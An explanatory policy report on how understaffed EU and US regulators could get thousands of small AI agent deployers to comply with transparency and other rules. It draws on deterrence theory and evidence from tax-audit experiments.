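# Enforcing AI rules on thousands of small AI agent deployers

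## Small AI agent deployers, their legal duties and the regulators who check them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take a series of actions, such as sending messages or making purchases, with little human direction. Large companies make most of these models, but thousands of small firms and individuals now build agents on them. Laws in the European Union and the United States apply to these firms and individuals. The authorities that enforce these laws can examine very few of them, so the practical question is how an authority with a small staff could get most of them to comply.

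A three-person firm might sell a booking agent to hair salons. The agent reads a customer's message, checks the salon's calendar, proposes a time, takes a deposit and sends a reminder. The firm did not train its own model. It pays a model provider, the company that makes the underlying model and sells access to it. It also rents servers from a cloud host, lists the product in an app store and collects the deposits through a payment processor. If any of these suppliers cut the firm off, the agent would stop working or stop selling.

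Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU's AI Act doesn't define "agent". The Act regulates AI systems, and an agent meets every element of that definition. When an agent is built on another company's model, the Act therefore regulates both the model and the system on top of it, with separate duties for each. The system's provider is whoever develops it (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, while a deployer is anyone who uses it in the course of business. The three-person firm is a provider, every salon that buys its agent is a deployer, and a salon owner who builds a similar agent for her own shop is both.

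Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" differently, reserving it for the firm between the model's developer and its users that adapts the model to a particular use. They observe that such firms are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, although they shape the model for the settings where harm occurs. In its plain sense, *small deployer* covers any small firm or person that builds or runs an AI agent on someone else's model, whichever label EU law gives them.

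### How many there are

Nobody knows how many small businesses deploy AI agents, and no public register would allow anyone to find out. The EU's database of AI systems is meant for those in the AI Act's high-risk class and those whose providers have claimed an exemption from that class, so a booking agent never has to be listed.

The available substitutes for a count of small AI agent deployers all measure something else. Business surveys count firms that use AI, including those that only draft emails with a chatbot, and Eurostat's main survey of business technology leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. Marketplaces count listings, but one developer may have dozens, a discontinued product may stay listed for years, and a firm that sells to salons over the phone has none. Model providers and payment processors have the best data in their customer accounts, but these records are private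 and do not show whether a customer runs an agent.

The possible number of small deployers ranges widely. At the high end, it includes most companies in the Union, since any small company could run an agent. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act this summer, note that most companies in the Union are small or medium-sized and that most of those are micro or small. At the low end are organisations that have come forward voluntarily. More than 180 have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, according to EUbusiness in *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), though not all of these will be small or have anything to do with agents. Companies outside the EU can also count. Article 2, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*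 (2026), covers providers that place a system on the EU market wherever they are established, which includes a two-person company in Toronto with customers in Lyon.

An authority that does not know whether its country has five thousand small deployers or two hundred thousand cannot say what share it inspects each year. It also cannot draw a random sample of them, which is the normal way to measure compliance.

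### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the AI Act, on transparency, matters most for the booking firm. The firm has to design its agent so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. If the agent generates text, images, audio or video, the output has to carry a machine-readable mark. A recital of the Act allows the underlying model to do the marking, so a small firm may be able to rely on its model provider for this. The salon has its own duty to label any deepfake it publishes, such as an AI-made video that shows a real client with a haircut she never had.

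These duties are in force. The Omnibus postponed much of the Act, but the law firm Cobalt stresses that Article 50 kept its date of 2 August 2026. The only exception was for systems already on the market before that date, which had four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks.

A second group of rules bans certain practices. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists nine, among them harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring. Eight have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which applies from this month, concerns AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Under the Omnibus, a provider breaches this ban if it sells a system intended for such images, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. The second condition applies to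 a two-person firm with a general image agent, not only to makers of "nudification apps". A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system to produce such images.

Most of the Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, and an agent's architecture has little effect on whether it counts as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues sort agents by the domain they work in, the actions they take and the people whose rights they affect. A customer service agent that answers queries and processes refunds falls under Article 50 and data protection law. If it feeds into credit or insurance decisions, it may become high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. The three-person firm could move from the first group to the last by selling salons a feature that screens stylists' job applications.

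The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Once the duties apply, providers will need risk management, technical documentation, logging, a quality management system and a design that lets a person oversee the agent. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, keep logs and put a competent person in charge.

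In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found that the provider must design for human oversight and tell the deployer how to carry it out, but the deployer has no clear duty to put those measures in place. A further duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment, also starts on 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It will not apply to many small private firms. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) lists private employment systems among the high-risk uses that the assessment leaves out.

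Three reliefs in the Omnibus matter for small firms. All small and medium-sized enterprises can now use the simplified form of quality management, previously open only to microenterprises. A provider that concludes its system falls in a listed area but poses no significant risk can still leave the high-risk class, now with a shorter registration form, but it must document its assessment and show it to an authority on request. Finally, a type of system lawfully on the market before the cut-off date may stay there without the new duties as long as its design does not change significantly. This could exempt a recruitment agent launched in 2027 for years. How long is hard to say, because model providers retire old models and nobody has settled whether replacing an agent's underlying model is a significant change.

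Many small deployers will not know which class they are in, and it would be unfair to blame carelessness. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert-led study of 106 AI uses in which nearly 40 per cent could not be conclusively classified. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents. An authority that treats every breach as calculated will misjudge many of the deployers it oversees.

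The United States has no general federal statute on AI agents. The main federal rule is a much older one, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce and applies to firms of any size. If the booking agent invents a discount or hides a fee, the firm is responsible much as it would be for a human receptionist. State laws add more specific duties. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Utah requires a business to disclose that a customer is talking to generative AI if the customer clearly asks. A Texas act that applies from January 2026 mostly bans the intentional use of AI for ends such as unlawful discrimination or inciting self-harm, and places few other duties on ordinary private firms.

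### Four types of duty

For enforcement, the source of a duty matters less than what it takes to check it. The duties fall into four types.

| Type of duty | Examples | Start in the EU | How an authority can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside | Notice that one is an AI; deepfake labels; machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026; marks on older systems 2 December 2026 | Use the agent as a customer would |
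| Recorded inside the firm | Documentation, logs, quality management, written risk assessment | High-risk systems only: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Demand the files or visit |
| Behaviour of the agent | Banned practices; human oversight; no deception or discrimination | Bans: February 2025 and December 2026; oversight: with the high-risk duties | Observe many runs, or act on complaints |
| Registration or identification | Entry in the EU database | With the high-risk duties | Search the database |

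The California and Utah rules belong in the first row, and Section 5 and the Texas act belong mostly in the third. Some duties fall into two rows. Human oversight, for example, concerns behaviour, because it depends on whether anyone steps in when the agent goes wrong, but an inspector will usually have to judge it from logs.

For a typical small deployer, only the first and third rows contain anything today. The booking firm must show its customers that they are dealing with an AI, and its agent must not do anything illegal. The Act does not yet require the firm to keep records that would let an inspector reconstruct what the agent did last month, and it never will unless the firm moves into a high-risk use. The firm does not have to tell the authority that it exists either. Visible duties, such as disclosure, are easy to check once someone has found the agent. Duties about the agent's behaviour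 are the most important and the hardest to check, because an agent may treat a thousand customers properly and mislead the next one. Gardhouse and colleagues add that harm may come from the interaction of model, external tools and settings, so it may be unclear whose failure it was even after an incident.

### Who checks

News coverage of the AI Act's enforcement has focused on the size of the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. In early October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a New York Times figure of about 40 for the safety unit. The whole office had about 125 staff in late 2025, Gardhouse and colleagues report, against a goal of 140, and the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose models wanted 200 working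 on the Act as a whole. Pay partly explains the shortfall. Senior technical posts at the AI Office carry base salaries of roughly $52,000 to $109,000, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers $200,000 to $340,000.

Those numbers are bleak, but they mostly don't affect the booking firm, because the AI Office normally doesn't supervise small deployers. The Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider, and systems that are part of very large platforms and search engines. A small deployer builds on someone else's model, so it normally falls outside all three categories. The national market surveillance authority, which also checks products after they reach the market, supervises it instead. Even when a salon uses an agent sold by the model company itself, under the Omnibus the AI Office supervises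 the model company and the national authority supervises the salon.

The AI Office's early work fits this division. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its new complaint tool accepts reports only about providers it supervises, so a customer misled by a booking agent has to find the right national office to complain to.

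Identifying the responsible authorities has not been easy. Member States had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact, but in March 2026 the Commission's list held eight contact points out of 27, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). In June, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was still asking readers to help complete its overview of the national authorities. Some of the confusion comes from the Act itself, which leaves existing sector regulators, such as bank supervisors and the bodies that check medical devices, in charge of AI in their own fields. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, counts all of these regulators in its total. A small firm that adds an insurance product to its booking agent may come under a second supervisor without realising it.

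National authorities have ample powers but too few staff. According to European Commission guidance, they can monitor systems remotely, obtain documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. Gardhouse and colleagues add that they can visit business premises unannounced. Published staffing figures are scarce. The clearest comes from Germany, where a draft law of September 2025 foresaw 100 full-time posts for the national body. Those staff would also run a help desk for businesses and a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test systems under supervision.

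A generous assumption is that 40 of the 100 do nothing but inspect small deployers, and that each completes 20 full inspections a year, reading files and testing the agent. That makes 800 inspections. If Germany has 10,000 small deployers, the inspection rate (the share of regulated firms examined in a year) is 8 per cent. If it has 100,000, the rate is 0.8 per cent, and the average firm can expect a visit once in 125 years. If the same 40 people checked only the visible duties, and it took two hours to open an agent's chat window, look for the AI notice and file a report, each could do about 800 checks a year, or 32,000 in total. This assumes that the inspectors have a list of agents to check, and all the inputs except the 100 posts are guesses. The forty-fold difference follows directly from assuming 800 quick checks or 20 full inspections per person, but a gap of roughly that size seems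 hard to avoid, which is why the type of duty matters so much.

The authorities know they will depend on tips, and the Commission describes complaints from individuals as an essential contribution to enforcing the Act. Complaints work tolerably well when an agent double-books an appointment, but badly when it quietly quotes higher prices to some customers, because customers can't see what others paid. Private lawsuits will do little to make up for this, because the Act gives individuals no right to sue under it, although other EU law may.

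Inspection rates barely apply in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers almost the whole consumer economy by opening investigations and bringing cases, and has no programme of routine inspections for firms that run AI agents. Under Section 5, it generally cannot fine a firm for a first breach. State attorneys general enforce state laws alongside their offices' other work. The Texas act requires the attorney general to send a notice and allow sixty days for repairs before suing, so a small deployer's first contact with the law there is likely to be a letter, if it has any contact at all.

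### Why the best evidence comes from tax

No one has yet run an experiment on how small AI agent deployers respond to inspection. Tax authorities have long faced a similar problem, because they oversee very many small businesses, can audit only a small fraction of them each year, and have difficulty seeing breaches from outside. Since the 1990s, several have let researchers choose at random which taxpayers receive an audit, a visit or a warning letter, and then compare their tax returns with those of taxpayers who were not chosen. Random selection avoids a common bias in enforcement data: inspectors usually go where they already suspect something, so inspected firms look worse than others whatever effect inspection has on them.

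Tax enforcement is an imperfect comparison because a tax authority usually starts with a list of taxpayers and a return from each, and it can measure compliance in money. The market surveillance authority has no list, receives nothing from a firm like the one with the booking agent, and has to decide for itself how serious a missing AI notice is. Tax results are therefore a more reliable guide for some of the four types of duty than for others, and least reliable where an authority would first have to discover that the firm exists.

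## What theory predicts when few deployers are inspected

Economists usually treat a firm's decision to obey a rule as a choice between paying to comply now and risking a penalty. Becker (1974) stated the idea in general form in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, arguing that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money elsewhere. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to income tax in 1972.

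Some of the duties on small deployers have only two possible answers. A booking agent either tells customers that they are dealing with an AI or it doesn't. For a yes-or-no duty, Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, a survey of research on environmental enforcement, puts the deterrence condition in one line. A firm that cares only about expected profit complies if

c ≤ p × F

where c is the cost of complying, F is the fine, and p is the detection probability, the chance that the authority finds the breach by inspection or in any other way.

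Suppose a country has 10,000 small deployers and 20 inspectors, who each complete 15 inspections a year. Together they carry out 300 inspections, enough to cover 3 per cent of deployers. If an inspector who visits a firm in breach finds the breach 70 per cent of the time, the firm's chance of being caught is 0.03 × 0.7, or 2.1 per cent a year. If complying costs €5,000 a year, a firm that weighs only expected costs will prefer to comply only if the fine exceeds about €238,000 (€5,000 ÷ 0.021).

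In Becker's model, an authority can deter violations more cheaply by inspecting less and raising fines, because inspectors cost money while a fine only transfers it. If offenders are risk-neutral, halving the probability of detection and doubling the fine keeps deterrence the same and saves on salaries. At the limit, this means almost no inspections and enormous fines.

Becker himself recognized that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Heyes adds that inspectors make mistakes, so a system that relies on rare, ruinous fines will sometimes ruin a firm that did nothing wrong. A more basic problem is that most small deployers don't have €238,000 to pay a fine.

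### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay everything it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because they can lose only $30,000. In the model, people with very few assets take no care.

Suppose the typical deployer in the example has €50,000 to lose. However large the nominal fine, its expected loss from ignoring the rule is 2.1 per cent of €50,000, or €1,050 a year. Compliance costs €5,000, so a firm that compares the two won't comply. To change that by inspection alone, the authority would have to raise the detection probability to 10 per cent, which takes about 1,430 inspections a year and 95 inspectors instead of 20.

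Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that writers have often lumped together offenders who escape and offenders who cannot pay. The difference matters here because a larger fine can make up for a low chance of being caught, but not for an offender's inability to pay.

Some firms will still comply, because costs differ. Heyes expresses the compliance rate as the share of firms whose cost is below the expected penalty. If compliance costs in the example were spread evenly between zero and €10,000, about one firm in ten would have costs below €1,050. If the €5,000 were a one-off cost that bought five years of compliance, the firm would weigh it against the expected loss over all five years. The chance of detection over that period is about 10 per cent, which makes the expected loss slightly more than €5,000, so the same firm would comply. Low inspection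 rates therefore undermine recurring duties, such as keeping logs, much more than one-time design changes.

The AI Act further limits the fines small firms face. Article 99 allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, including missing transparency notices. The ceiling is the higher of the two figures for large companies, but the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises under Article 99(6). The Commission's draft of the Omnibus extended this treatment to "small mid-caps", companies just above that size.

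If the deployer in the example has a turnover of €400,000, its maximum fine for a missing AI notice is €12,000, well below the €50,000 it could lose, and its expected fine is €252 a year. The firm would need a turnover of nearly €8 million for a €238,000 fine to be lawful under the limit of 3 per cent of turnover. If fines were the only threat, the authority would need almost 400 inspectors to make it worthwhile for the firm to obey a duty that costs €5,000 to meet.

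There is a reason for the caps, even though those figures make them look like a mistake. Watson (2025) linked surprise inspections by the US workplace safety agency to census data on individual plants and found that high fines reduced employment and made closure more likely, while low fines had the opposite effect. A legislature that wants small AI firms to survive therefore has grounds for keeping fines modest. Firms also risk more than a fine, since the authority can order them to take a product off the market. For a firm that sells only one agent, that could cost the whole €50,000.

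The condition also predicts that many firms will comply with cheap duties. If adding a sentence such as "I'm an AI assistant" takes €100 of a developer's time, an expected fine of €252 is enough to make it worthwhile. A firm that weighs only these costs would add the notice but skip a risk assessment that costs more than the expected fine.

One remedy Shavell considers for firms that cannot pay is compulsory liability insurance, which gives a firm a reason to be careful if the insurer can observe its care. If the insurer can't, the firm may take less care than before, since someone else now pays. An insurer could check whether a booking agent displays a notice, but would struggle to judge how the agent behaves across thousands of conversations.

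Another remedy is to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. This excludes firms that could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case, a drawback Shavell returns to in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005). Most small deployers would fail to meet this requirement. Shavell's remaining proposals include direct safety regulation, which would again require inspectors, and making other parties liable.

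### What changes when someone else reports

Although tax audits are rare and fines are moderate, most people in rich countries pay most of their income tax. Henrik Kleven and four co-authors explained this in 2011 with a small extension of the Allingham–Sandmo model, which they tested in an audit experiment in Denmark.

A taxpayer hides an amount of income e from a tax at rate τ. If nobody notices, she saves τe. If the authority catches her, she pays the tax after all, plus a fine of θ times the evaded tax. The detection probability p(e) can depend on how much she hides. Her expected gain is

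τe − p(e) × (1 + θ) × τe

She hides more income as long as this rises, and stops where its slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to e and cancelling τ gives

p(1 + θ)(1 + ε) = 1

The new symbol ε is the elasticity of detection, the percentage by which the detection probability rises when she hides 1 per cent more.

If the chance of detection does not depend on the amount hidden, ε is zero and the taxpayer hides either everything or nothing. With a fine equal to the evaded tax (θ = 1), she hides everything whenever the detection probability p is below one half. If detection does depend on the amount hidden and p is 5 per cent, she would stop hiding more only where ε reaches 9, meaning that hiding 1 per cent more raises the chance of detection by 9 per cent.

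Third-party reporting requires someone other than the taxpayer to send the authority facts about her. This creates a point where ε is that large. Her employer has already reported her wages, and her bank has reported her interest. She can leave out the cash from weekend work at little risk, but if she leaves out wages too, a computer finds the mismatch and p jumps towards 1. The model therefore predicts that taxpayers will honestly report the income that others report and evade heavily on the rest, even though the general audit rate is the same for both.

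In the yes-or-no case, no amount is hidden, so ε drops out and the reports act directly on p. If a third party's reports raised the probability of detection in the running example from 2.1 to 90 per cent, the fine needed to make compliance worthwhile would fall from €238,000 to about €5,556 (€5,000 ÷ 0.9). The deployer with €50,000 could pay that, and Article 99(6) would allow it for any firm with a turnover above about €185,000. Nothing else in the example lowers the necessary fine to an amount an ordinary small firm could pay.

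The 90 per cent depends on the report containing the fact that matters and on the authority acting on it. A payment record, for example, doesn't show whether a chat window carried a notice. If all 10,000 firms were in breach when reporting began, 20 inspectors would receive 9,000 cases, or 450 each. That load would shrink once firms believed the system worked, but the authority would have to get through the first year to convince them.

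Elasticity still matters for an agent's behaviour, which comes in degrees. An agent that misleads one customer a month will probably go unnoticed, but if it misleads a hundred a day, some will complain. Detection therefore rises with the scale of the harm. Complaints work as a rough form of third-party reporting, though only for harm that customers can see.

### Inspecting past offenders more often

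An authority without such reports can still use its inspections better. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms seemed to obey environmental rules despite weak enforcement. *Regulatory Dealing*, a later paper on the same puzzle, describes an environmental agency that rarely pursues the violations it sees, penalties that are small compared with the cost of complying, and firms that comply a significant part of the time anyway.

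The puzzle may be smaller than it looks, because official compliance rates count a firm as compliant unless inspectors have established a breach. Heyes cites a 1979 study in which congressional auditors found that only 3 per cent of the sources the agency classed as meeting air-emission standards actually met them. Harrington's solution is still useful to a short-staffed authority.

*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) describes a scheme in which the authority sorts firms into an ordinary group and a target group. Firms in the ordinary group face few inspections and small fines, while those in the target group face many inspections and large fines. A firm moves to the target group when an inspector finds it in breach, and it can return only after an inspector finds it complying.

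Complying thus lets a firm in the target group avoid the fine and earn a chance to leave the group, which can make compliance worthwhile even when it costs more than the expected fine. Firms with low compliance costs comply in both groups, firms with very high costs comply in neither, and those in between comply only while they are in the target group.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this on 114 students. Participants in the target group faced a 50 per cent chance of inspection and a fine of 300, so violating cost 150 on average, while complying cost 200. When participants who were inspected and found compliant had a 90 per cent chance of leaving the group, the model predicted that everyone there would comply, but 37 per cent of choices were violations. When the chance of leaving was only 10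 per cent, the model predicted that everyone would violate, but only 49 per cent of choices were violations. The higher chance of leaving reduced violations, but by much less than the model predicted.

Concentrating inspections helps in the running example even without that effect. If 300 inspections are spread over 10,000 firms, no firm with a €5,000 compliance cost and €50,000 to lose has enough reason to comply. If they are concentrated on a published list of 2,100 firms, each listed firm has a one-in-seven chance of inspection and a 10 per cent chance of detection, which is just enough. About a fifth of the deployers would then comply instead of none, but the other 7,900 would know they would not be inspected.

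Friesen shows that targeting brings no advantage if the goal is full compliance, because a firm that always complies never has to fear the target group. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, notes that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that firms are identical and that the authority knows their costs.

The threat of closer scrutiny next year may not deter small AI deployers, because it works only on a firm that expects to exist next year under the same name. A developer who can close one company and list the same agent under another has little to fear from a bad record, unless the record is tied to the developer rather than the company.

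### Escalating sanctions

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, proposed arranging sanctions as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with advice and persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if the firm doesn't respond, and keeps the power to close the business at the top. Many firms will comply once someone explains the rule, and punishing them straight away wastes money and goodwill. The regulator rarely uses the most severe sanctions, but they give firms a reason to take its advice seriously.

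Warning before penalizing suits small deployers who break rules by mistake, but a calculating firm can wait for the warning before it complies. Suppose the first breach found brings only a letter and a second brings a loss of €50,000. A firm that plans to comply after the letter expects to lose nothing by breaking the rules until then. The Texas repair notice and the Federal Trade Commission's weak powers over first breaches both create this incentive.

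*How Transplanted Institutions Diverge*, a study of a Chinese pilot that fined polluters for every day a violation continued, reaches a similar result in its model. Before an inspection, firms behave the same whether they face the daily penalty or a single fine. After detection, the model predicts that the escalating penalty pushes firms towards compliance, while a single fine leaves them inclined to continue the violation. It also predicts that large firms install cleaner technology, while small firms cut output but pollute as much per unit as before. A small agent deployer might likewise drop customers rather than fix the agent.

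Escalation is a strong deterrent once a firm has been warned. If the authority is sure to return within the year, a warned firm faces a 70 per cent chance of losing €50,000, an average loss of €35,000, so it will pay the €5,000 to comply. But return visits use up inspections. If all firms start in breach, 300 inspections allow about 176 first visits and 124 return visits, so only about 1 per cent of deployers are made to comply in a year. Shimshack and Ward (2018) add that a threat against frequent violators costs the regulator more to maintain, because it has to carry out the threat more often.

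Escalation works much better for duties that an inspector can check quickly from outside, provided that the authority knows where the agents are. At 800 quick checks per person a year, the pace assumed for Germany, the same 20 inspectors could check all 10,000 agents in under eight months. Nearly every firm without an AI notice would get its letter, and waiting for the letter would save the firm only a few months of compliance costs.

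### Gatekeepers

In 1986, the law professor Reinier Kraakman examined when the law should enlist a "gatekeeper", a private party that can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who won't sign false accounts. He argued that the strategy makes sense when ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoer, the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene, the gatekeeper can detect misconduct at reasonable cost, and the wrongdoer can't switch to a more obliging gatekeeper.

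Shavell reaches a related conclusion from the judgment-proof problem. Extending liability to another party reduces risk to the extent that this party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. If the 10,000 deployers all depended on ten suppliers, 300 inspections a year could cover each supplier 30 times a year, instead of each deployer once every 33 years, and a large supplier can pay its fines.

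A gatekeeper can side with its customer. For example, employers and workers could agree to under-report wages and split the saved tax. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) explains why large employers seldom do this. At a company with thousands of staff and proper business records, one resentful or careless employee can expose the scheme. A family shop that pays its two workers in cash runs no such risk, so third-party enforcement breaks down among the smallest firms.

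This gives some reason for optimism about small deployers, because their suppliers are often very large. A model provider with thousands of employees and millions of customer records has little to gain from covering up for one booking firm. A freelance developer who builds an agent for a friend's salon is more like the family shop.

Kraakman's condition about alternatives is harder to meet, since a deployer can move to another provider or run an openly available model on its own server. Gatekeepers may also be too strict. A supplier that earns €40 a month from a customer and fears a large fine has a strong incentive to cut off doubtful customers, including many who are acting lawfully.

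### What the models assume

All of this assumes that the firm knows the rule, has some idea of the risk and compares the two. For small AI deployers, any of these assumptions can fail, and the consequences for the authority depend on which one does.

A firm that has never heard of Article 50 of the AI Act does not expect a fine for breaching it. Ten times as many inspections would not change the firm's behaviour until it heard about one of them. A letter explaining the duty might change it at a tiny fraction of the cost. Deployers who are unsure how the Act classifies their agent may also overestimate or underestimate their obligations.

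In the deterrence condition, p is the chance of detection as the firm perceives it. The typical deployer in the running example complies if it believes this chance is 10 per cent, even though the true figure is 2.1. An authority could therefore increase compliance a lot by making enforcement more salient to firms, without adding inspectors. How long firms would keep overestimating the chance after several years without a visit is an empirical question.

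Becker denied that his approach requires perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, and people can respond to incentives without doing sums. But they respond less sharply than the condition implies. Cason and Gangadharan's participants violated more often as violation became more profitable, but without the sudden switch the theory predicts. In the ordinary group, about 17 per cent of choices were violations even when complying cost almost nothing and was clearly the better choice. In the target group, participants still complied at least 19 per cent of the time when complying cost far more than the expected fine and violating was the better choice. The study's estimates gave no role to risk aversion, and a model in which people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more fitted the data well. Small firms in Uruguay also departed from the theory. They reacted to letters about tax audits,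 but not to the size of the audit probability in the letters.

Some people also obey the law because it is the law. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, notes that the standard model counts only money, while a manager may also want to follow the rules or cooperate with the regulator. It warns that monetary incentives can crowd out this motive, so people may come to see a fine as the price of breaking a rule they once felt a moral duty to follow. A salon owner who would have labelled her AI-made pictures out of decency might, after a €200 fine, start to ask whether the label is worth €200.

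## Field experiments with tax audits and visits

Studies of random audits and visits in Denmark, the United Kingdom and the United States have measured how much an inspection changes a firm and how long the change lasts, two questions that theory can't settle.

### The Danish audits

Kleven and colleagues tested their model in an experiment on 42,784 taxpayers. The Danish tax authority picked about half of them at random for a thorough audit and deliberately did not audit the rest. The taxpayers had already filed their returns, so the audits showed how they reported when they expected no unusual scrutiny.

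Auditors found that taxpayers had left out 0.23 per cent of the positive income (income before losses and deductions) that employers, banks and others had reported to the authority, and 17.1 per cent of the positive income that no one else had reported. Auditors miss some unrecorded cash, so the true gap is probably wider.

Wage earners might simply be more honest than business owners, which would produce the same gap. Self-employment income allows a fairer comparison, because third parties report only some of it. Self-employed people hid 0.33 per cent of the income that third parties reported and 17.7 per cent of the rest.

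Kleven and colleagues also ran regressions to find which facts about a taxpayer predicted an error. Social variables, such as sex, age, marriage and church membership, explained very little. Variables that describe what the authority could see, such as whether the person had any self-reported income, explained far more. The regressions are weaker evidence than the self-employment comparison, because some people may choose self-employment partly because it leaves room to evade. But they suggest that a regulator would learn more from knowing what records exist about a firm than what sort of person owns it.

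British audits fit this pattern less closely. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019) found that reports from third parties predicted how much income a person had left out, but not whether they had left any out. Among those with employment income, 28.5 per cent had underreported it, compared with 2.6 per cent in Denmark. Part of the difference comes from the sample, since only about a third of British taxpayers file their own returns, and they tend to have complicated affairs.

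The year after the audits, audited Danes self-reported more income than those who had not been audited. Their income reported by third parties didn't change, presumably because there was almost nothing to correct. The authority also sent letters to a random selection of employees from both halves of the sample. It told some that it would certainly audit their next return, and others that it would audit half of the people in their group. Both letters raised self-reported income, and the certain audit raised it more, although later experiments have had conflicting results on whether the stated probability matters. The self-employed, who are the closest match to small AI deployers, received no letters.

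The experiment covers only one year of after-effects. Advani and colleagues point out that a tax authority won't leave promising cases alone for several years to preserve a control group.

It also took 21 per cent of the authority's annual audit resources. If the AI regulator in the running example used the same share of its 300 inspections, it could inspect 63 firms chosen at random, if it had a list to draw from. If 36 per cent of them were in breach, the true rate for all deployers would probably lie between 24 and 48 per cent. That estimate would be rough, but far better than anything an AI authority has now.

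### Visits and letters from the IRS

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has tested a form of contact much less demanding than an audit.

American employers deduct income tax and payroll taxes from wages and pass the money on to the IRS, which collects more than 70 per cent of its revenue this way. An algorithm flags firms that seem to be falling behind, and the IRS routinely visits those at highest risk. Boning, Guyton and colleagues studied the next-highest risk group in *Heard it Through the Grapevine* (2018). It comprised 12,172 firms that the IRS would mostly have left alone, half of which had 14 employees or fewer.

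Early in 2015 the IRS sent officers to visit about a third of these firms, chosen at random. The officers explained how tax collection works, discussed the firm's record and gathered basic information, but did not audit the books. Another third received a letter noting that their payments had fallen and setting out their duties and the possible penalties. The remaining third received neither. Firms that the algorithm flagged again after three months got a second visit or letter.

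People still quote the very large effects that Boning, Guyton and colleagues reported in their 2018 draft. In the version published in 2020, they measured the same experiment differently and found much smaller effects.

| Group | 2018 draft | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Visited firms, one quarter later | 276% more tax paid | $3,686 more per firm |
| Visited firms, four quarters later | 98% more | $1,652 more per firm |
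| Firms sent a letter | 34% more, for one quarter | No average gain; 3 percentage points more firms paid something, for one quarter |
| Other clients of a visited firm's tax preparer | 2% more after one quarter | $243 more each after four quarters |
| Subsidiaries of visited firms | 9.3% less after one quarter | More, but on unreliable data |

The main cause is the scale the draft used. Many of these firms had paid nothing, and zero has no logarithm, so the draft used the logarithm of tax paid plus one dollar. On that scale, going from $0 to $10,000 is an increase of 9.2, while doubling from $10,000 to $20,000 is an increase of only 0.7. Visits mostly moved firms from paying nothing to paying something. In the control group, 58 per cent of firms paid some tax in the next quarter, and a visit raised that share by 12.9 percentage points. This shift accounts for about 1.2 of the 1.325 increase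 on the logarithmic scale, which the draft converted into 276 per cent. If the draft had measured tax in cents, the same payments would have produced an increase of about 580 per cent.

The dollar figures don't have this problem. The extra $3,686 equals about 35 per cent of what the visited firms had paid in the quarter before the visit, so a short conversation with an official still had a large effect. The letter's 34 per cent has no matching effect in dollars, since firms that got a letter paid an average of $94 more in the next quarter, with a margin of error several times that size.

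The control group is also relevant to evaluating enforcement of AI rules. Payments by firms that the IRS did not contact recovered too, because the algorithm had flagged them at a low point. Similarly, if a regulator warns the worst agents it can find and sees an improvement six months later, it can't tell without a control group how much of that improvement the warnings caused.

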